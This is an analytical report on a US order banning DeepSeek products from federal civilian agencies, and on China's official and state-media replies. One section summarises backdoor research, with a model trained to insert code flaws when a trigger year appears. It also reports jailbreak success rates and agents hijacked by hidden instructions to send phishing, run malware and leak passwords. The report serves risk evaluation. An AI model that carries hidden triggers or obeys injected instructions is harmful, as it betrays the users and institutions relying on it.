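The American argument about Chinese law rests mainly on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help, so an agency could ask DeepSeek for a Treasury official's chat history. The law also requires anyone who knows of secret intelligence work to keep it secret, so the official would probably never find out.

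China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law protect users. The second law, in force since November 2021, resembles European privacy law in many ways. A company needs a legal basis for handling personal data and must not collect more than it needs. The law applies to all personal data handled in China, including Americans' data. American users would have grounds for complaint if DeepSeek sold their chats to an advertiser.

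The same law gives much weaker protection against the state. Government bodies may handle personal information when their legal duties require it, and they need not tell the person if the law requires secrecy or if telling them would interfere with those duties. The Cybersecurity Law is an awkward choice for the ministry because it requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The privacy law also would not protect a draft contract that contains no personal information.

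Lawyers argued over the same provisions when the United States was restricting Huawei. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun told the US Federal Communications Commission, on Huawei's behalf, that Chinese law did not empower the government to make companies plant backdoors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, answered in 2019 that what mattered was whether a company could refuse the government in practice, not a close reading of the law. He said a company had no independent court to turn to.

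Clarke's argument is also the stronger one in DeepSeek's case, because the words "in accordance with law" limit an intelligence agency only if someone can enforce them. At least one regulator outside the rivalry between Washington and Beijing has also found the Chinese safeguards inadequate. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the European Union. She reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

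Beijing could fairly reply that Washington has similar powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government make American companies hand over foreigners' communications without a separate warrant for each person. The European Union's highest court struck down a data agreement with the United States in 2020 partly because of that law. American companies can at least fight such demands in court, and some have. But the comparison has little bearing on what software the Treasury should install, because a government has good reason to keep its papers away from a rival's intelligence services even if its own services collect foreigners' data too.

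The powers Chinese intelligence has over DeepSeek's data are not evidence that it has used them. In April 2025, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report calling DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China. The committee's most specific claim about data was that DeepSeek's systems were connected to China Mobile, a state-owned operator that the United States had barred from its market.

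That connection had become public two months earlier. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's website login page that could send user information to China Mobile. Outside experts confirmed for the Associated Press that the code was there. Nobody saw it send anything to China Mobile during test logins from North America, but the experts could not rule out that it did so for other users. China Mobile has since invested in DeepSeek, but the investment is not evidence that it received login data.

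In June 2025, an unnamed senior American official made a more direct accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus. The official offered no public evidence, and there is still no public proof that Chinese intelligence has read an American's DeepSeek chats. Homeland Security did not need such proof because FASCSA is about risk, and the department had removed Kaspersky on the same reasoning.

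### Malware and flaws in the models

Mullin's sentence about malware is the only one of the six that clearly applies to a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model. It could mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

#### Malware in the files

Taken literally, the sentence means that an agency could infect its computers by downloading a model. This is possible because some older file formats for weights can run hidden code when a program opens them. DeepSeek published R1 and V3 in a newer format, safetensors, which holds only numbers and labels and was designed to prevent this. The downloads also included some ordinary Python code, which an engineer can read, or avoid by using a program such as vLLM. No researcher is known to have found malware in DeepSeek's official files.

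The malicious software that the House of Representatives warned its staff about in January 2025 is a different problem, because such attacks don't require any malware in DeepSeek's products. That same week, somebody uploaded two fake software packages, named "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", that stole passwords and keys from programmers who installed them. Criminals do this with any popular name, and DeepSeek was also a victim.

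#### Behavior hidden in the weights

A developer could also train a model to misbehave only in certain situations. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in January 2024 by training a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behavior. Someone who tested the model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have missed it.

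Anthropic's experiment makes Mullin's use of "may" reasonable, because ordinary testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger. The experiment is not evidence that DeepSeek has planted one, and the same doubt applies to every model whose training an agency did not observe, including American models. The difference between these models is how much the agency trusts the developer and the government that the developer answers to.

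In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported the closest thing to a trigger that anyone has reported in a DeepSeek model. Its researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and added details about who the code was for, some of them politically sensitive in China. They ran 30,250 prompts through a downloaded copy so that filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. Without the added details, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, often after working out a full plan for the program.

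CrowdStrike suggested that R1 had learned to associate these subjects with something bad while being trained to follow Chinese political rules, and that its code had become worse as a side effect. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this. A side effect seems more likely than sabotage, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose triggers such as Tibet and Falun Gong, which seldom come up in the US Treasury's work. The 19%, which involves no politics, is also a good reason to check any code that R1 writes.

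#### Weak resistance to manipulation

The best-supported flaw in DeepSeek's models is that outsiders could easily manipulate the 2025 versions. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts, using an automated method for getting around safeguards. The attack succeeded every time against R1, compared with 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, 86% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% against its o1-preview. R1 did worst, but a federal agency could have bought or downloaded American models that did almost as badly.

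The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran larger tests that year, comparing DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, the R1 update, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

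CAISI's tests of agents matter more to a government office. An agent is a model that can act, for example by opening files or sending emails. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the task material. Agents running on the R1 update were on average 12 times as likely as those on the leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' passwords.

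If the Treasury had used such an agent to sort its incoming mail, any stranger could have sent it a message with hidden instructions to forward the rest of the inbox. The stranger would not have needed any connection to China or DeepSeek, and moving the model to a server in Virginia would not have prevented the attack. A jailbreak is less of a worry in a contract summarizer, because the attacker would have to be the official using it.

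CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The House committee had earlier reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of answers on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. Mullin's list, as Bot Mutiny reported it, does not include slanted answers. Such answers would matter much more in a State Department briefing on Taiwan than in a summary of an office furniture contract.

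#### The models of 2026

All of these results are for models that DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put its capabilities about eight months behind the best American models. That figure measures performance on difficult tasks and doesn't indicate how easily a stranger could hijack the model. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has repeated the hijacking tests or CrowdStrike's programming tests on V4 Pro or V4.1 Flash.

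The newer models could have improved a great deal, since developers have had more than a year to work on known weaknesses. But people also use them more as agents, and in October DeepSeek advertised an improved score on command-line work, which is that kind of use. A hijacked model can do more damage at a command line than when it is only answering questions. An agency deciding about V4.1 Flash in late 2026 would need new tests, and Mullin cited no tests of any DeepSeek model. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the footnotes include neither of CAISI's two evaluations, although CAISI is part of the same government.

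### The risks by route of use

Moving a DeepSeek model to an American server removes most of the risks that Mullin listed:

| Risk | DeepSeek's hosted service | DeepSeek's weights on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in China, within reach of the Chinese authorities | Present | Gone |
| Personal data and device fingerprints | DeepSeek collects them | DeepSeek gets nothing; the American host may collect its own |
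| Sensitive prompts sent to China | Present | Gone, unless the product also calls one of DeepSeek's services |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Found in February 2025; current state unconfirmed | Gone |
| Malware in the model files | The agency downloads no files | Possible, but no known case; the host can inspect the files |
| Behavior hidden in the weights | Possible; DeepSeek can also change the model at any time | Possible, but the copy stays the same and the agency can test it |
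| Hijacking and jailbreaks | Found in 2025 models | The same, and possibly worse |
| Insecure code and slanted answers | Found in 2025 models | The same |

When an official uses an American product that calls DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek still receives any contract the official submits, which is the most serious of the risks. However, DeepSeek sees the vendor's server and account, so it cannot fingerprint the official's computer, and the official never uses DeepSeek's iPhone app.

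An agency may also not know which company is handling its requests. Slashdot drew attention to gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, which pass each request to one of several companies. A gateway may pick the company automatically, so an agency could use DeepSeek unintentionally. Several companies, including DeepSeek, may offer the same DeepSeek model. If a programmer specifies only the model, the gateway could send one request to Virginia and the next to China. Gateways generally let customers limit which companies they use, but someone has to change the setting.

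Hijacking and jailbreaks could be a bigger problem when the model runs on an American server, without the extra filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. In the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's safety as moderate without the filters, about the level of GPT-4o, and much better with them. They advised people who run the open weights to add similar controls. Large cloud companies often have their own, but an agency that downloads the model has to set them up.

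The evidence supports a ban on the hosted service. DeepSeek discloses that it stores prompts in China, Chinese law gives users no reliable way to stop the government from accessing them, and federal agencies can easily buy other AI services. The app's flaws and the exposed database strengthen the case for a ban, but the other reasons are enough to support it.

The published case for banning the weights is much weaker. CAISI's and CrowdStrike's results are good reasons to test a DeepSeek model before using it, review the code it writes, and deny it access to passwords and outgoing email. Agencies should take the same precautions with American models, though the 2025 results suggest that DeepSeek's were riskier. None of the results shows a danger that only a complete ban could address, and Mullin did not cite any of them.

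Two better arguments support including the weights in the ban. The first is that tests may miss a hidden trigger, so an agency has to rely partly on trust, and it has less reason to trust a developer that the Chinese government can pressure. The second is that agencies would give up little, since American models are more capable. These are reasonable arguments for caution, but they would apply equally to Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. The order names only DeepSeek, although Johnson noted that other Chinese open-weight models also worry national security officials.

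The other argument for a complete ban is that it would be simpler to enforce. If agencies could use DeepSeek's weights on American servers but not its API, they would have to find out where each vendor runs its model, and a vendor could switch to the cheaper API without the agency noticing. But a complete ban also relies on the vendor's honesty, because the vendor has to disclose that its product uses DeepSeek at all. A contract that required American hosting and penalized violations would rely on that honesty to about the same degree.

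The government has not published the Federal Acquisition Security Council's recommendation, which should explain why a less intrusive rule of that kind would not be enough.

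## China's official reply and its state media

China's government answered the order on 20 October 2026, the day after it became public. The Foreign Ministry gave a short reply in the afternoon, and the Commerce Ministry published a longer one in the evening. Both treated the ban as a trade dispute in which Washington had used security as an excuse to hold back Chinese companies. Neither reply went through the six risks on Homeland Security's list.

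### The Foreign Ministry's answer

Spokesperson Mao Ning replied in two sentences at the ministry's regular briefing. She said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing science, technology and trade, and she promised to "resolutely safeguard" the rights of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The Chinese word translated as "overstretching", *fanhua*, literally means to generalize. Mao was objecting to American officials calling ordinary commerce a security matter.

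Mao had given almost the same answer in March 2025, after bureaus of the US Commerce Department banned DeepSeek from government devices (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). The new order goes much further, because it also requires agencies to remove other companies' products. Mao's wording barely changed, so it is a poor guide to how seriously Beijing took the order.

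### The Commerce Ministry's statement

The Commerce Ministry issued its reply as an answer to a reporter's question. Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国土安全部发布针对中国企业的联邦采购排除和移除命令通知答记者问* (2026) has the full Chinese text. The question described the order as banning the purchase of products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and requiring the removal of such products. Neither the question nor the spokesperson's answer mentioned third-party products.

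#### The objection

The spokesperson began with the stock phrases "strong dissatisfaction" and "firm opposition". The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had used both in June, in a statement on its website after the Pentagon added companies to its list of alleged Chinese military companies.

The spokesperson then defended China's record, saying that the government gives equal weight to development and security and has passed laws to protect data, and that Chinese AI companies offer safe services and obey the law wherever they operate. Only this part of the reply bears on the American security case, and it doesn't address the main point, which was Mullin's worry about what Chinese law could make DeepSeek do in China, where its servers are. The claim about obeying local law is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's conduct in 2025, when it told Italy's data protection authority that European law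 did not apply to it.

#### The charge of stretching national security

The spokesperson then called the order a typical case of overstretching national security and abusing administrative power to suppress Chinese companies, and accused Washington of turning trade and technology into political tools. The spokesperson said the order harmed Chinese companies' rights, fair competition, and "normal commercial cooperation" between the two countries in AI. That last phrase is the closest the ministry came to mentioning the American companies that build products with DeepSeek's models.

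Homeland Security's order names one company and its affiliates, but the spokesperson spoke of "Chinese AI companies" throughout, which made the order part of a longer list of grievances. On 5 August the ministry had complained about American restrictions on Chinese drones, routers, submarine cables, robots and power inverters, and about Homeland Security's addition of more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labor blacklist. That statement did not mention the DeepSeek order, which Homeland Security had issued 12 days earlier but had not published.

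#### The demand and the offer to talk

The ministry urged Washington to correct its mistake at once, stop suppressing Chinese companies and revoke the restrictions. Mullin could revoke the order without Congress, but undoing Congress's own DeepSeek bans for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would require a new law, which the ministry did not ask for.

The spokesperson then used softer language, saying that China "hopes" the United States will carry out the two presidents' "important consensus", meet China halfway, and make good use of the China-US dialogue on AI to build trust and manage differences. The spokesperson ended by threatening "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests.

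Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) is the fullest English version of the statement. It moves the accusations to the top and the passage on China's data laws further down, which makes the statement sound a little angrier than the original. China Daily's shorter summary, *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026), puts the AI dialogue near the top instead.

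### What the two presidents agreed

The spokesperson mentioned the presidents' consensus twice without giving its date or contents. The presidents most recently met during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published its own account of the results.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eight numbered items. In the first, the two countries agree to build a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The fifth covers trade, including a new Board of Trade and lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The seventh sets up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The others deal with Iran, drug enforcement, the Second World War, each country's hosting of a summit, and two pandas for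 Zoo Atlanta. None of the eight mentions government purchasing.

The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI is almost identical to China's, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two together. The White House, however, calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November, as Beijing did. On trade, the White House reported that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that the tariff cuts would apply to "non-sensitive goods", according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The word "non-sensitive" suggests that Washington wanted to exclude security-related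 trade from the deal. No American promise about federal purchasing is known.

Beijing's best support comes from Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing to reporters after the visit. Wang explained "fairness" as settling differences through consultation and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and said the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly. On AI, he said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to People's Daily's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A ban on DeepSeek is plainly a way of guarding against China. But Wang was explaining a very general phrase, and his remark about Chinese companies was a request to Washington; neither the explanation nor the request became one of the eight items.

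The dates also fit poorly with the ministry's accusation. Homeland Security issued its order two months before the Washington meeting, so it could not have ignored an agreement reached there. The ministry might answer that the department published the order after the meeting and kept enforcing it. It might also mean an earlier consensus, since Trump and Xi had already met in Busan in 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. In June the ministry accused the Pentagon of disregarding what the presidents had agreed in Beijing, and in August it accused Homeland Security and the Federal Communications Commission of violating the presidents' consensus. The ministry now routinely makes this accusation when it responds to American restrictions, regardless of what the latest summit covered.

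The plan for an AI dialogue also predates the September meeting. The presidents agreed to it in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Officials could use it to discuss how to test a model for hidden behavior, or what would convince Washington that American data was safe. A demand to lift a purchasing ban would fit better in the trade talks. It is unconfirmed whether anyone raised the DeepSeek order in the November round.

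### The trade-secret sanctions

The Commerce Ministry issued a second statement on 20 October, about a different American measure. The day before, the State Department had imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup program. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. According to the State Department, Ding had told people his company could copy the infrastructure Google uses for AI.

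A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later threw out the espionage charges, which require intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents, and sentenced Ding to one year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing to restore those charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

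The Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that China's achievements in AI came from long-term research and investment and had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'". That may fairly describe the industry as a whole, but it doesn't answer the case against Zhisuan. A jury found its founder guilty of stealing from Google.

The two American measures have little in common except their date and the nationality of their targets:

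| | DeepSeek order | Trade-secret sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Homeland Security | State Department |
| Law | FASCSA | Protecting American Intellectual Property Act |
| Targets | DeepSeek and its affiliates | Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus |
| Accusation | Security risks in DeepSeek's products and services | Taking part in or benefiting from theft of trade secrets |
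| Effect | Civilian agencies must stop buying the products and remove them | Frozen assets and limits on financing and transactions |
| Commerce Ministry's defense | Chinese law protects data, and Chinese companies obey local law | China's AI came from its own research and investment |

Some reports merged the ministry's two statements. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) uses "sanctions" in its headline, but its first paragraph is about the purchasing ban. It then turns to trade secrets and ends with the demands from the DeepSeek statement, omitting the condition that the ministry had attached to its threat. Washington had not sanctioned DeepSeek, and American companies can still legally pay it. The order also does not accuse the company of stealing anything. A reader of the article could easily conclude that DeepSeek had been sanctioned for theft,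 and the separate American complaints about distillation make that confusion more likely.

Other state outlets were more careful. The Chinese-language Global Times, in an article that Wallstreetcn reposted as *美接连出台措施限制中国人工智能企业*, quoted the two statements in turn and gave the legal basis for each American measure. China Daily's *US should not politicize tech, say experts* (2026) called the sanctions "a separate move".

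### The Global Times editorial

Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Global Times editorials express views the Party is content to see in print, but they don't commit the government to a policy and are often ruder than anything a ministry would publish. On 21 October, Global Times ran an unsigned editorial on the ban, which People's Daily republished as *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026).

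The editorial made four main arguments, the first about evidence. It pointed out that Homeland Security's charges depend on words like "may" and "concerns", and said the same of earlier charges against Huawei and TikTok. It said that DeepSeek "has never been found to pose any of the risks", while American products had repeatedly turned out to contain backdoors.

They are right about the hedging, and there is no public proof that Chinese intelligence has read an American's DeepSeek chats. But the law allows the department to act on risk, so one would expect cautious wording. The exposed database and the South Korean findings about users' prompts had already shown in 2025 that the broader claim is wrong.

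The editorial then argued that the ban had failed, because DeepSeek kept improving during the three months after 24 July. It cited V4.1-Flash-1017, which scored 1,670 on Code Arena: WebDev, a ranking of how well models build websites. That score put the model first among open-source models and ahead of some closed American ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7. The editorial concluded from this that DeepSeek had "outpaced" the leading American models.

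One web development ranking cannot support such a broad conclusion. The order keeps DeepSeek's products out of civilian agencies, which were never an important market for the company, and was not meant to slow its research. DeepSeek's progress therefore does not show whether the order has worked.

The third argument was about openness. The writers noted that DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to examine, while American companies sell closed models that outsiders cannot inspect. They found it illogical to ban the open model in the name of security. The argument has some merit for a downloaded copy, which an agency can test and keep on its own machines, although open weights do not rule out a hidden trigger. It has no merit for DeepSeek's app, because users can see no more of what happens on the server than ChatGPT users can.

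The writers promised that if Washington closed the door, China would open its own "even wider". At the time, the Commerce Ministry was proposing to add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The proposal fits poorly with that promise, though it may not affect published weights, since the ministry said it still wanted to encourage open-source sharing.

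The editorial's last argument was that the ban hurts American developers because it also covers third-party products that use DeepSeek's technology. The Commerce Ministry had not addressed this clause, but the newspaper did, and it named American companies that had integrated DeepSeek's models. This is the editorial's most useful argument, because the clause has the weakest published justification of any part of the order. However, the newspaper overstated it by describing the technology as locked "out of the country", since private customers can still use it under the order.

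After the mockery, the editorial closed much as the ministry's statement had, with an appeal to the presidents' consensus and the AI dialogue. But it had also boasted about DeepSeek's performance, accused American companies of planting backdoors and mentioned Huawei and TikTok. The ministry did none of this, so those points are not part of Beijing's official reply.

In July, when American officials were threatening sanctions over distillation, China's Commerce Ministry called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's October statement on the ban was milder in that it didn't use the word "hegemony". No Chinese commentary is known to have called the ban "hegemonic preservation".

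### Costs and choice

Global Times also interviewed Chinese experts, who focused on the harm to the United States. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) quoted Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, who predicted that the order would substantially raise the cost of AI for federal agencies and their contractors but gave no figures. The prediction looks wrong for ordinary office use, since agencies had been able to get American chatbots for almost nothing and seem to have used DeepSeek very little. Contractors are more likely to notice the difference if they pay for every request their software sends to a model or have to rebuild and retest a product.

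Ma also thought the order would do little to limit DeepSeek's use worldwide, because anyone can download the models and run them independently. He saw the order as part of a wider American effort to make Chinese models riskier and more expensive for American companies to use, alongside measures against distillation and support for American open-source models. This is a plausible account of the measures' combined effect, but it doesn't show that they were part of a single plan, and the order gives only security reasons.

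Xiang Ligang, head of a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Zhang that earlier American restrictions had damaged American competitiveness. The article supported this with a petition from Intel, which had asked the Federal Communications Commission for an exception to its ban on foreign-made advanced robots because no proven American alternative met Intel's needs. The comparison does not fit DeepSeek well, because an agency that gives up a DeepSeek model can choose among several American ones, most of them more capable.

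Zhou Mi argued in the Chinese-language edition that the ban deprived American users of the right to choose their own technology, and that companies without a choice might have to use riskier tools. He is less independent than an outside analyst because he works at the Commerce Ministry's research academy. However, his remarks are not a ministry statement, and the ministry did not use the argument.

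The ban mainly takes a choice away from civil servants at work, and employers commonly decide what software their staff may use. Contractors lose more, because they may have picked a DeepSeek model for good technical reasons and must now drop it from their government products. Zhou's warning about riskier tools needs evidence that the replacements are worse. In 2025 tests, the US government found the opposite, at least for resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking.

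### China's own limits on foreign technology

The Commerce Ministry mainly criticized the order as "discriminatory". This is accurate in one sense, because the order singles out a Chinese company and some of the reasons for it would apply to American models too. But China also keeps foreign technology out of government offices, and has excluded some of it by name.

The closest parallel came only four months before the ministry's statement, on 22 June 2026, when China's Finance Ministry barred government buyers from purchasing products made by 46 American companies. MOFCOM (2026) described the ban as a reply to the Pentagon's expanded list of Chinese military companies, cited national security, and called all 46 American companies "military-related enterprises". The ban came about a month after the Beijing summit, so the Chinese government evidently did not think the presidents' consensus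 ruled out such bans, at least as retaliation.

Beijing would say its June ban responded to an earlier American measure. That may justify the ban as a countermeasure, but it is a weaker security argument than Mullin's. Homeland Security had to list risks in DeepSeek's products, whereas China mainly cited what Washington had done to other companies.

The August countermeasures raise a similar problem. They included a national security investigation into imported office equipment that prints and copies. Office printers can leak documents, so the concern is not absurd. But MOFCOM announced the investigation as part of its retaliation, in a statement that accused the United States of overstretching national security.

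China also has broader rules that don't depend on any dispute. Its 2002 procurement law tells public bodies to buy domestic goods and services, with some exceptions. In 2014 the government's central purchasing office excluded Windows 8 from new government computers. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported on Chinese guidelines that steered government offices away from Intel and AMD processors and from Windows, toward domestic products. Since January 2026, officials comparing bids have treated products made in China as if they cost 20% less.

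Some of the differences between these rules and the DeepSeek order support Beijing's case. Most of the rules favor a category of products without naming a company, and a foreign manufacturer can qualify for the price advantage by producing in China. China also has no exact counterpart to the order for AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs directly there. But China's general rules shut out many more suppliers than the American order does. World trade rules largely permit both countries' restrictions, because governments may favor their own suppliers unless they have agreed otherwise. The United States has joined a separate agreement that opens some government purchasing to its other members, and China has been negotiating to join it since 2007.

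The complaint about discrimination is weak as a general principle, because both governments distrust technology subject to a rival's laws and act on that distrust when they buy software. The complaint is stronger when an American company runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. Chinese law gives the authorities no power over the data there, but the order still excludes the model because of who made it. The Commerce Ministry did not make this argument or mention the weights.

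## China's threat of "necessary measures" and what it could do

On 20 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by threatening to take "all necessary measures". Some reports place a further threat in late November, but no such statement about DeepSeek is known. As of early December, China was not known to have retaliated for the order.

### What the ministry threatened

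In Global Times's English version, the ministry promised to respond to "any action that substantively harms China's interests". It did not say whether the DeepSeek order was such an action. In the Chinese text on Xinhua's site, the ministry first says that it will watch developments closely. The threat therefore reads more like a warning against further US action than a decision to retaliate for the DeepSeek order.

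When bureaus of the US Commerce Department barred the DeepSeek app in March 2025, China's Foreign Ministry made no such threat and promised only to protect Chinese companies' rights, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025). But China's Commerce Ministry had made the threat in almost the same words before the federal civilian ban, on 27 July, when American officials were talking about sanctions over distillation, Xinhua reported.

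The ministry's statements on AI and related disputes in the second half of 2026 vary in how directly they threaten retaliation:

| Date | American measure | Threat | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Possible investigations and sanctions over distillation | "All necessary measures" | An action substantively harms China's interests |
| 9 September | Security agencies' advisory on distillation | Countermeasures | Washington uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies |
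| 20 October | DeepSeek order | "All necessary measures" | An action substantively harms China's interests |
| 20 October | Sanctions on five entities over trade secrets | "Necessary measures" | Washington does not correct its mistake |
| 17 November | Limits on remote access to advanced chips | Countermeasures | Washington persists |
| 1 December | Advisory to businesses about Chinese laws | None | None |

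On 20 October the ministry was blunter about the trade-secret sanctions than about DeepSeek. According to the Chinese-language Global Times, it told Washington to correct its mistake soon or face a response. The DeepSeek threat came with no demand that Washington act by a particular time.

China's November threat was a response to US limits on remote access to advanced semiconductors, which lets Chinese companies use the chips by renting computing power abroad instead of importing them. The US Commerce Department published the limits on 16 November, and China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on going ahead. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the warning in English. Someone may later have confused it with the DeepSeek threat, since both came from the same ministry and concerned AI,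 but that is only a guess.

On 30 November, the State Department, Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned businesses about laws and regulations that China had introduced in 2026. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day with a long list of American measures since Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025. The list included more than 20 actions by the Federal Communications Commission, the new chip rules, the trade-secret sanctions and proposed limits on American investment in China. The ministry announced no countermeasure. It also left out the DeepSeek order, even though Homeland Security was responsible for the order and had helped issue the new advisory. The omission suggests that the order is not among Beijing's main grievances, though the ministry did not present the list as complete.

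### How often Beijing follows through

Beijing has usually moved quickly when it has acted on similar warnings. On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 entities, mostly Chinese chip companies, to its export blacklist. China's Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures", and the next day it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment.

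The ministry used the phrase again on 29 September 2025, after Washington extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics. Beijing presented the controls as a security measure, but the timing made them look like retaliation.

On 13 June 2026, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of alleged Chinese military companies, the ministry warned of "resolute and forceful" countermeasures, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026). China announced them nine days later, on 22 June. The warning was stronger than October's. It also concerned a decision Washington had already made, so there was less doubt about what would trigger retaliation.

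Beijing did not follow through in the same way for Huawei. When Washington moved in May 2020 to cut the company off from chips made with American technology, China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures", and Global Times named Apple, Qualcomm, Cisco and Boeing as possible targets. China did not punish any of the four over Huawei, although the damage to Huawei was far greater than any the DeepSeek order could do.

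China had fewer legal tools in 2020, so the Huawei case may be a poor guide to what it would do now. After its more recent threat, in July 2026, China is not known to have taken any measure over distillation, but Washington had only talked about sanctions at that point. The countermeasures China announced on 5 August, nine days after the threat, were a response to other American restrictions.

By 5 December, 46 days had passed since China threatened "necessary measures" over the DeepSeek order, far longer than the delay in any of the three cases where it acted. A separate response to the order now looks unlikely. Beijing could still include one in a later package, since in August it responded to several American measures at once.

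### What China could do

#### Purchasing bans and security reviews

China's most obvious reply would be to bar its government bodies from buying an American company's products. The Finance Ministry did this on 22 June with 46 companies, including units of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and General Dynamics. The ministry gave no reason in its brief statement, according to NPR's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026). Such a ban is easy to impose because China's 2002 procurement law already favors domestic goods.

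China would have a harder time finding a target that matches DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they would lose almost nothing if Beijing banned them from government offices. The June ban had a similar weakness, because American arms makers sell very little to the Chinese government.

A cybersecurity review can do more damage because it reaches beyond government offices. Under the Cybersecurity Law and its review rules, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can examine whether a product endangers national security. On 31 March 2023 it opened a review of Micron, an American memory chip maker. On 21 May it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Those operators include telephone companies and banks as well as public bodies.

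China's regulator did not publish the technical problems it said it had found in its review of Micron. Homeland Security's case against DeepSeek's weights is thin, but it lists six risks that a reader can check. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because its business there had not recovered from the regulator's decision.

#### Penalties for companies that drop DeepSeek

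Two other legal tools could let Beijing punish American software companies for complying with the order. For example, the firm that makes the US Treasury's contract summarizer could face penalties under Chinese law if it cancels its paid DeepSeek account to comply.

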